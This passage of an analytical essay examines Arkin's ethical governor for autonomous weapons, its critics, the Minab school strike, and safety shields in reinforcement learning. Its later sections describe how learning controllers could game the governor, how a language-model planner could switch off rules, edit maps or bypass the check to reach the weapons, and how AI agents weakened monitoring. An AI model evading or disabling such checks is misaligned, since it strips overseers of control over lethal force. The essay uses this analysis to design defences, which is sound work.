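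Sharkey suspects that human-level discrimination, with common sense and an awareness of the battlefield, may be beyond what computers can feasibly calculate. He expected computers to achieve at most limited discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years. Arkin answers that declaring something impossible does not make it so, and points to supersonic aircraft, space stations and self-driving cars. He sees no fundamental scientific barrier.

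Arkin is probably right that there is no barrier to machine discrimination, since people can discriminate and Sharkey suspects a barrier but does not prove one. But an army cannot conclude from this that a particular robot can do the job this year. Arkin agreed with Sharkey's more modest claim that nobody could yet rely on a machine to discriminate as well as a soldier.

### A back end without a front end

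Sharkey objects that the governor is a "back-end system" that depends entirely on information from other systems that nobody has developed yet. It has no sensors of its own, and he writes that it cannot tell a baby from a wounded soldier, or a grandmother in a wheelchair from a tank.

This is accurate, and it follows from keeping the ethical check separate from perception. But the governor can be no more reliable than the statements it receives, just as a judge, who doesn't collect the evidence, can reason well from forged documents and still reach the wrong verdict.

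Some of Sharkey's other claims about the governor go too far. He calls it merely a suggestion for software, although Arkin's students had a working prototype by 2009. He also writes that it has no inference engine and no method for resolving conflicts between laws, but the prototype had a simple interpreter for its rules and gave prohibitions priority over obligations when they conflicted. He is right that the governor cannot work out how a legal principle applies in a situation its programmers did not foresee. If the rules list hospitals and the wounded are lying in a hotel, nothing in the governor extends the protection to the hotel.

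Sharkey also blames the language that researchers use. He borrows the term "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned that programmers mislead others, and themselves, when they name part of a program "UNDERSTAND" because that is what they hope it will do. McDermott suggested calling it something like "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood. Sharkey applies this to the adaptor's "guilt", which he says works like a thermostat. He thinks "weapons disabler" would be a more neutral name.

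The variable TargetDiscriminated may need renaming more than "guilt" does. Arkin's team stated clearly that the robot feels nothing, so few careful readers would be misled about guilt. TargetDiscriminated sounds like a fact about the target, but it records only that one number was larger than another. An operator who saw "ScoreAboveThreshold" in the log instead would remember to ask where the score came from.

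### Two problems of proportionality

The governor's weapon search deals with what Sharkey calls the easy proportionality problem, which is choosing and aiming a weapon to minimize collateral damage. The US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". Sharkey imagines an attack near a school with 200 children. Good software might select a bomb that kills 50 of them instead of all 200.

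The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. Someone has to weigh the expected deaths against the military advantage, which is uncertain because a strike that turns the local population against an army may set back its aims. Sharkey considers this a qualitative and subjective decision that only an accountable human commander should make.

Arkin's prototype uses its necessity table to answer the hard problem, but the people who filled in the table and rated the target supplied the answer. The table reflects a question on Sharkey's list, such as how the neighbors will react, only if an officer considered it when assigning the rating.

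The philosopher Vincent Müller, who defends autonomous weapons, thinks it is perfectly acceptable for people to make this judgment in advance. His model in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016) is the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships. A commander sets it to fire freely only when fast objects approaching the ship are almost certainly hostile. Similarly, a commander could release an armed drone over an area of ocean that only the enemy's navy is likely to occupy.

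This works well at sea, where there may be no civilians for miles. It works less well for a convoy on a road, because the facts that the commander weighed can change before the robot fires. A rating of 4 that was reasonable at dawn may still be in the robot's memory at noon, when the convoy is driving through a market. The governor would recalculate the casualties, but not the value of destroying the convoy.

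Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, objects to replacing this judgment with a calculation at all. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he argues that the laws of war presuppose human beings who interpret them. He compares the decision to kill with a trial, in which people have to weigh the evidence and ask whether a rule fits the case. In his view, a machine that produced verdicts more efficiently would not be a substitute for that.

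Arkin replies to arguments of this kind that a robot doesn't need a human's full moral faculties to outperform soldiers. This answers Asaro if the law requires only a lawful result, but the robot's record is irrelevant if the law also requires a person to decide. Asaro's argument is strongest in cases such as the hotel full of wounded soldiers, where applying the words of a rule and understanding its purpose lead to different results. It is less persuasive for a gun that shoots down missiles.

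### The comparison with human soldiers

Arkin answers nearly every critic by asking how well people do. He reports that in the survey of American troops in Iraq, 17% of soldiers and marines agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, a finding that bears directly on discrimination. In the same survey, 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines said they had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite their training. Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to keep to the laws of war in the horror of battle, and he calls simply being human "the weakest point in the kill chain".

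Sharkey replies that bad conduct by soldiers does not show that machines would behave better. He would spend the money on finding out where soldiers' ethical reasoning fails, and on better training and supervision. Arkin doubts that this would be enough, because war crimes have persisted despite a century and a half of legislation and advances in training.

Both have a point, but the survey cannot show which is right. It measured attitudes and what troops said they had done, not how often soldiers mistake civilians for combatants. A soldier who hates civilians may still be better than a robot at recognizing them. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to give soldiers and robots the same scenes and count the mistakes of each.

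In *Robots and respect*, Robert Sparrow argues that Arkin's test relies on a controversial and essentially consequentialist view, one that judges conduct by its results. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill twelve civilians in a town and robots would wrongly kill ten. On Arkin's view, the army should send the robots. Someone who thinks that every attacker owes each civilian a serious effort to tell them apart from the enemy would first ask whether a robot can make that effort. Saving two more lives is a strong argument for the robots, and Sparrow's objection would be hard to explain to the two people who would die if the army sent soldiers instead. The objection is stronger when the forecast of ten deaths is only a guess.

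Critics and defenders disagree much less once they say where they would use the robots. Sparrow accepts that confining them to restricted domains may make discrimination much easier. Müller thinks it fairly feasible to recognize tanks and submarines, but expects telling individual combatants from civilians to remain very difficult for some time. Arkin has wars between states in mind, and writes that ethical robots are not a short-term goal for current conflicts, which he describes as typically counterinsurgency. Yet his team took the funeral and wounded bomb-planter scenarios from Afghanistan and similar conflicts, where recognition is hardest.

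### A moratorium or a ban

Instead of a ban, Arkin prefers a moratorium that would keep states from deploying these weapons until the weapons met international standards. He endorsed the moratorium that Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for in April 2013.

Arkin thinks a ban would fail in any case. States already had missile-defense systems and other weapons with some autonomy, and he recalls that Pope Innocent II banned the crossbow in 1139 with little effect on its use. The law already forbids any weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. Müller argues similarly that whether a robot can comply is an empirical question, and that the law prohibits those that can't.

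Arkin accuses Human Rights Watch of inconsistency. In 2003 it had urged armies to use precision-guided bombs in cities, so he asks why, before anyone has done the research, it would forbid a technology that might also save civilians. The two positions are compatible, however, because a guided bomb carries out a human's decision more accurately, while the organization objects to robots making the decision.

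Sharkey wants robots prohibited before their development is complete. He points out that a robot is not legally a weapon until somebody arms it, and that arming it may be a simple addition once the rest of the robot works, as it was with the Predator drone in 2001. A state that is losing a war would then use its robots whether or not they could discriminate. His model is the treaties on land mines and cluster bombs. The United States, Russia and China did not sign them, but he writes that those weapons have had little substantial use since.

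A moratorium allows evidence to settle the question, so it seems the better policy if states would keep to it, which is a lot to assume. Arkin described a 2012 US Defense Department directive as almost a moratorium already, but Müller notes that states can change such policies whenever they like. A moratorium also needs a test for when to end it, and Arkin's test requires error rates for soldiers that the survey did not provide.

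### What AI targeting has done so far

There is little public evidence on how accurately AI recognizes targets in war, and armies have obvious reasons to keep their error rates secret. The closest evidence concerns Project Maven, the program that brought AI into American targeting. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis by the monitoring group Airwars of the program's early use in Somalia, found that civilian harm increased and found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the version published by The Intercept, adds that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that the AI made targeting more accurate.

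An increase in deaths after the military introduced AI does not show that AI caused it, since the number of strikes or the choice of targets may have changed in the same period. Maven also assists people and is not an autonomous weapon. Still, the Somali record does not support Arkin's hypothesis, which predicts that machines will eventually make attacks more discriminating.

### The school in Minab

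On February 28, 2026, in the first hours of the US-Israeli war against Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. It killed 123 children, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The New York Times (2026) reported that the school stood on the same block as buildings used by the naval branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and that its site had once been part of their base. One person familiar with the strike told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. The school had been there for years and had its own website.

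Some people in the American military had information that could have prevented the attack. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note, and the relevant computer systems did not share data, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that the platform for developing targets also displayed alerts about the old intelligence.

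Accounts differ on how much AI was to blame. The military planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day with the help of Anthropic's language model Claude. Press reports citing US officials blame over-reliance on AI along with the outdated intelligence and the ignored warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who held people responsible, and points out that reviewers with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. The Pentagon began an investigation in March but had not released its findings by late November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

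These accounts can be reconciled. The old records would have misled people even if they had planned slowly, but software that reduces days of planning to minutes leaves them less time to notice that the records are old, even if the software works as intended.

No ethical governor took part in the strike, but we can work out what one would have done with the same records. Suppose its rules included a prohibition on attacking schools and an obligation to attack the Guards' naval buildings:

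| What the governor checks | With the outdated records | With current records |
|---|---|---|
| Has the robot identified the target? | Yes, as a military building | Yes, as a school |
| Does a prohibition apply? | No, because no school is on the list | Yes |
| Does an obligation apply? | Yes | The governor does not need to check |
| What is the forecast of civilian casualties? | None | The governor does not need to check |
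| Decision | Permits the attack | Blocks the attack |

With the outdated list, the governor would have permitted the strike no matter how unimportant the target was. The adaptor would probably have switched off every weapon once the robot had a count of the children killed.

Minab is a harder case for Arkin than Don Howard's example of the Kunduz hospital, whose coordinates the robot would have had. The Minab strike also targeted a fixed building in a war between states, the conditions under which Arkin and Müller expected robots to do well. No account of the strike mentions soldiers acting from anger or revenge, the human failings Arkin most wanted to remove.

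Two features of Arkin's design might have helped. A weapon sent to stored coordinates checks nothing on arrival, but a drone that observed the building before firing could have detected children. The evidence generator was also supposed to consult outside intelligence, so it could have found the analyst's note if somebody had connected the two systems and recorded the note in a form software could use.

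An additional rule would have been more dependable than either. People at the Pentagon could ignore an alert about old intelligence because it was only an alert. In Arkin's format, a programmer could turn it into a prohibition that applied whenever nobody had checked the target's records within, say, 90 days. The governor would then block the attack until somebody looked at a recent photograph, even if it could not identify the building as a school. On a day with 1,000 targets, such a rule might block hundreds of attacks, and a commander in a hurry could still switch it off before takeoff.

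## What changes when the weapon's controller learns

People wrote every behavior of Arkin's simulated drone by hand. An army building such a drone today would probably train part of it on data, and the trained version might meet conditions of the self-modification objection that the prototype did not. Engineers could keep the governor and its rules unchanged and replace only the software around them. They might use a neural network to recognize targets, train the behavioral controller by trial and error while the governor checks its proposals, or install a planner that can write code and open the robot's own files.

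The table shows how far each version satisfies the objection's premises about removing rules:

| Premise | Prototype | Learned recognition | Learning controller | Planner with file access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rules obstruct the machine's goal | Loosely | Loosely | Yes | Yes |
| The machine does not value the rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless training rewards lawful attacks | Depends on its training |
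| It represents the rules as changeable | No | No | Probably not | Probably |
| It can change them or build a successor | No | No | No | Yes |
| It is able enough to succeed | No | No | No, but it may find loopholes | Depends on its skill and on supervision |

### Learned target recognition

A network that labels objects has no mission and proposes no attacks, so it doesn't make any more of the objection's premises true. It only changes the evidence the governor receives.

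Recognition software that programmers write by hand makes mistakes too, but a trained network's accuracy also depends on how closely the battlefield resembles its training data. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler describes software that learns in cities to flag certain behaviors as hostile, though the same behaviors may be ordinary civilian activity in the countryside. Filler blames the person who relied on the software's certification without considering the context, which seems fair only if somebody told that person where the training data came from.

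*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps more of the uncertainty in perception than the single threshold in Arkin's prototype. The perception software returns a set of possible states, large enough to contain the true one with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%. A filter then permits an action only if it would be safe in every state in the set. If the camera images left open whether the man on the hillside was a guerrilla or a farmer, the set would contain both and the drone would hold fire. In tests on software that steers aircraft along taxiways, the method reduced the chance of an unsafe state compared with a filter that assumed perfect perception.

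The guarantee holds only on average, over cases that resemble the data used to calibrate the software. In a town of 2,000 people, a 95% guarantee allows the set to omit the correct label for about 100 of them, and all 100 could be civilians.

### A controller trained with the governor in place

A controller could instead be trained by reinforcement learning, earning 10 points for each target it destroys and nothing for an attack that the governor blocks. Unlike the prototype's controller, it would have a score that the governor could lower by blocking attacks, so the premise about an obstructed goal would be fully true. It still could not edit the rules, but training would give it a way to get around them.

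Suppose that before training the controller proposes 100 attacks. The governor blocks 50, all of them unlawful, rightly passes 48 and wrongly passes 2. Training then replaces the 50 blocked proposals with proposals that get through, which could happen in two very different ways:

| | Before training | Blocked proposals become lawful | Blocked proposals become the kind wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
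| Attacks blocked | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Lawful attacks carried out | 48 | 98 | 48 |
| Unlawful attacks carried out | 2 | 2 | 52 |
| Unlawful share of attacks carried out | 4% | 2% | 52% |

The governor is the same in all three columns. At first it catches 50 of the 52 unlawful proposals, or about 96%. After the bad kind of training it catches none, because the controller now proposes only the kind of unlawful attack that the governor misses. A test of the governor with one controller is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform with another.

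Real training would probably produce a mixture. If k of the 50 blocked proposals become unlawful proposals that the governor wrongly passes, and the rest become lawful, the unlawful share of passed proposals is (2 + k) / 100. Training raises this share above the original 4% when k is more than 2.

The number of blocked attacks falls from 50 to zero after both the good training and the bad, so a commander reading the governor's log could easily conclude in either case that the robot has learned the law. Reviewers who checked 20 randomly chosen attacks would find about 10 unlawful ones after the bad training and usually none after the good. They would need their own information about the targets, since the governor's records may contain the error that let the attacks through.

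What the controller learns depends largely on how it is scored. It could circle until the enemy soldiers at the funeral leave the cemetery, then attack them on the road. Or, if the governor's map places the cemetery slightly too far west, it could learn that an attack on the eastern edge gets through. If a success is worth 10 points and loses 10% of its value for every ten minutes of delay, attacking at once earns 10 points and waiting half an hour earns 7.29. Training then favors the immediate attack, provided the controller tries both options often enough, even though nothing in the controller represents a map or a rule.

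Engineers could change the score so that an attack earns −20 instead of 10 if investigators later find that it was unlawful. If they find out with probability q, the immediate attack is worth on average

10(1 − q) − 20q = 10 − 30q

Training then favors waiting once q is above about 9%, because attacking immediately is worth less than the 7.29 points from waiting. If the target can never be attacked lawfully, the alternative is to hold fire for 0 points, and training favors that only once q exceeds one third.

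In a simulation, the engineers know the truth about every target, so q can be 1. But if the simulator uses the same faulty map as the governor, it will count the attack on the cemetery as lawful and reward the controller for it. Engineers would have to score attacks using a more accurate map than the one they give the governor. Freezing the controller after training would prevent it from learning new loopholes on missions, but it would retain those it had already learned.

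Training can also undermine the guarantee on perception. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) point out in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that a new control policy changes which situations a machine encounters, so the calibration data may no longer be representative. A controller rewarded when the software reports "combatant" will tend to move toward places that produce that report, including places where the report is wrong.

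They address this by measuring the error rates separately for each true state. For the drone, engineers would estimate the share of farmers that the software mistakes for guerrillas, which does not depend on how many farmers the drone meets. These rates stay valid if the drone flies somewhere new, but may not if farmers start to look different, for instance because they carry long tools at harvest time. Scarbro and Mangal allow for some such change by using a range for each error rate and permitting an action only if it is likely enough to be safe throughout the range. The version with a full guarantee worked on their smaller test problems but was too slow for the largest.

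### What a shield guarantees

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced this kind of filter, called a shield, for systems that learn by trial and error. A program computes the shield from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of how the environment can respond. The program treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model allows. It finds the states from which the system can avoid a violation forever, and the shield permits only actions that lead to those states.

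The example is a controller for a 100-liter hot-water tank that must never overflow. Water flows in at up to 2 liters a second while the valve is open, and the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds. Opening it at 94 liters could add 6 liters before it can close, so the shield forbids opening it above 93.

A shield that looks ahead in this way could forbid the low pass over the cemetery, which Arkin's governor would allow, but only if the shield's model included how people run when they are frightened.

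Engineers can place a shield before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces unsafe choices. Arkin's governor is in the second position. Engineers who put a shield there have to decide how to score the choices it replaces. A penalty teaches the learner to avoid an unsafe choice, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that unsafe choices may remain in the finished controller. If the learner receives the replacement's score, training doesn't discourage it from proposing the unsafe action again. With either method, the shield has to stay on after training. If an override or a thief disabled an armed drone's governor, the drone would be left with a controller that might never have learned to avoid unsafe actions.

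The shield's guarantee holds no matter how badly the learner has learned, as long as the environment matches the model. In the training example, training did harm by increasing the number of attacks of the two kinds that the governor wrongly allowed. A correct shield would solve this problem because it would block both kinds.

The condition about the model is hard to meet. In the game used to produce the shield, any situation the model ruled out counts as a win for the system, so the proof no longer applies once reality departs from the model. An engineer can write down the possible flows for a water tank, but a model of a bombing mission would have to include where civilians are, and the statement of what must never happen would have to capture the law. A shield that used the outdated records of the school in Minab would have permitted the strike.

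Much recent work tries to relax this condition. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that exact knowledge of the environment is "seldom met in practice". They estimate how the environment behaves from samples and plan for the worst behavior that the samples leave plausible. For example, if a machine takes an action 100 times without an accident, the best single estimate of the accident rate is zero, but a standard 95% confidence interval extends to about 3.6%. After 1,000 trials without an accident, it still extends to about 0.37%.

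In experiments on small simulated problems, including versions of Pac-Man, shields built on single estimates often missed the required level of safety when samples were limited. The cautious shields met it but earned less reward at first, and in one game there were too few samples to build a cautious shield. Each measurement used only 15 runs, repeated with three random seeds, so the experiments could have missed rare failures.

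*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that an unshielded learner in a grid world with lava earned a reasonable score but kept breaking the safety rule, while shielded learners rarely broke it. The software generated its model automatically from the game, but an army cannot generate a model of a war that way. *ProSh* (2025) does not need the model, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of another learned component.

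Even a correct shield can permit considerable risk over a long mission. Scarbro and colleagues prove that if a shield with perfect perception limits the risk of each action to λ, the chance of disaster over n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

With λ at 1% and 50 steps, this limit is about 40%. The proof also assumes that the shield always leaves at least one action available. This assumption is easier to meet for an armed drone, since it can nearly always hold fire.

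All these guarantees assume that the learner cannot alter the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a "clear boundary" between learner and shield. In their model, the learner can only choose among listed actions, none of which rewrites the shield. Engineers have to build that boundary into a real robot.

### A planner that can reach the robot's files

Suppose an army uses a language model with software tools as the planner, so that the drone can diagnose its own faults on long deployments. The governor blocks an attack on a convoy and sends the planner a list of the rules involved. A model trained on a lot of code would probably recognize the field that switches each rule on or off, and the planner can write to the file that contains it.

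The planner now has a goal that the rule obstructs, represents the rule as something that can be changed, and has an action that changes it. Whether it switches the rule off depends on the remaining premises, which are whether its training made it value the rule and whether it could finish before people noticed. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its AI agents had weakened safety monitoring during routine tasks. An army should therefore not assume that a planner will leave the governor alone just because nobody asked it to interfere.

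Bain (2026), in *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks*, writes that no weapon can yet create its own ethical framework and operate independently of humans. But the self-modification objection requires much less than that, since permission to write to one file could be enough.

The planner could also defeat the governor without changing its rules. It could delete a hospital from the map, lower the certainty required to identify a target, or raise the convoy's importance from 2 to 5. It could also write a short program that sends commands straight to the bomb release. A check that compared the rules with an approved copy before takeoff would detect none of this. The protection has to cover everything the governor reads and every route to the weapons.

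Arkin's two-key permission for changing the permanent rules would help only if the planner could not obtain the keys or write to the memory by another route. Physical separation would be more dependable. Engineers could run the governor on its own processor, with maps and settings that only people on the ground can change, and wire the weapons to fire only on a signal from that processor. The planner could send proposals and receive answers. It might still represent the rules as changeable, but it could not change them. It could still find ways around the rules, so an army would have to audit the attacks that the governor permits.

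### Military systems and rules in 2026

Militaries have so far used language models mainly in planning and targeting software, such as the system that reportedly used Claude in the strikes on Iran. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that the debate about autonomous weapons risks overlooking this use, and that few benchmarks test how such models behave in military decisions. The Pentagon and Anthropic have already clashed, in February 2026, over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons themselves, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

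A governor on a drone would check a target only after targeting software had helped choose it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, an army would also need a check when the software draws up the list of targets.

The United States is meanwhile reorganizing its forces around such weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for drone operations in September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

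The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out American policy on these weapons. It requires commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an approved weapon needs a new review by senior officials if its algorithms change substantially.

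The training example shows why the word "substantially" matters. Retraining changes only the numbers inside a network, and the share of a weapon's attacks that are unlawful can rise from 4% to 52% while the weapon, its missions and its governor stay the same. A safer policy would require new tests after any retraining of the software that identifies targets or proposes attacks, however small the change looks.

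On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the update is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. This would be compatible with Arkin's governor if it only means that a robot may not act without authority. But if a robot must carry out every order from an authorized officer, the requirement would conflict with the governor, which exists partly to refuse unlawful orders.

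Outsiders have little information about how the Pentagon applies the directive. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review. A defense bill covered in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* would put some of the testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress. These reports could reveal that a controller had learned to exploit its governor, provided investigators recognized the attacks as unlawful.

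International rules are less developed. Major powers were still resisting binding controls at the November talks in Geneva, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

Recent designs that resemble the governor are mostly general or meant for civilian machines. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses rules with a default response followed by exceptions, and the last applicable exception takes priority. This suits a care robot, which has to adapt to its patient. In a weapon, someone could loosen a rule by adding an exception at the end, whereas in Arkin's design no added rule can outweigh a prohibition. *Mechanical Conscience* would let people audit a machine's accumulated deviations in real time, which could help them notice gradual changes in its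 controller.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is working on measurement instead. Its *ASIMOV* describes a program to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, each for a different approach, and Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* gives the program's length as 24 months.

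Such benchmarks could provide a large set of cases for comparing a weapon before and after retraining, which Arkin's two scripted missions did not. The testers would have to keep the cases out of the training data. Otherwise a learning controller could learn to pass the benchmark, just as it learns to pass the governor, without acting any more lawfully in the field.
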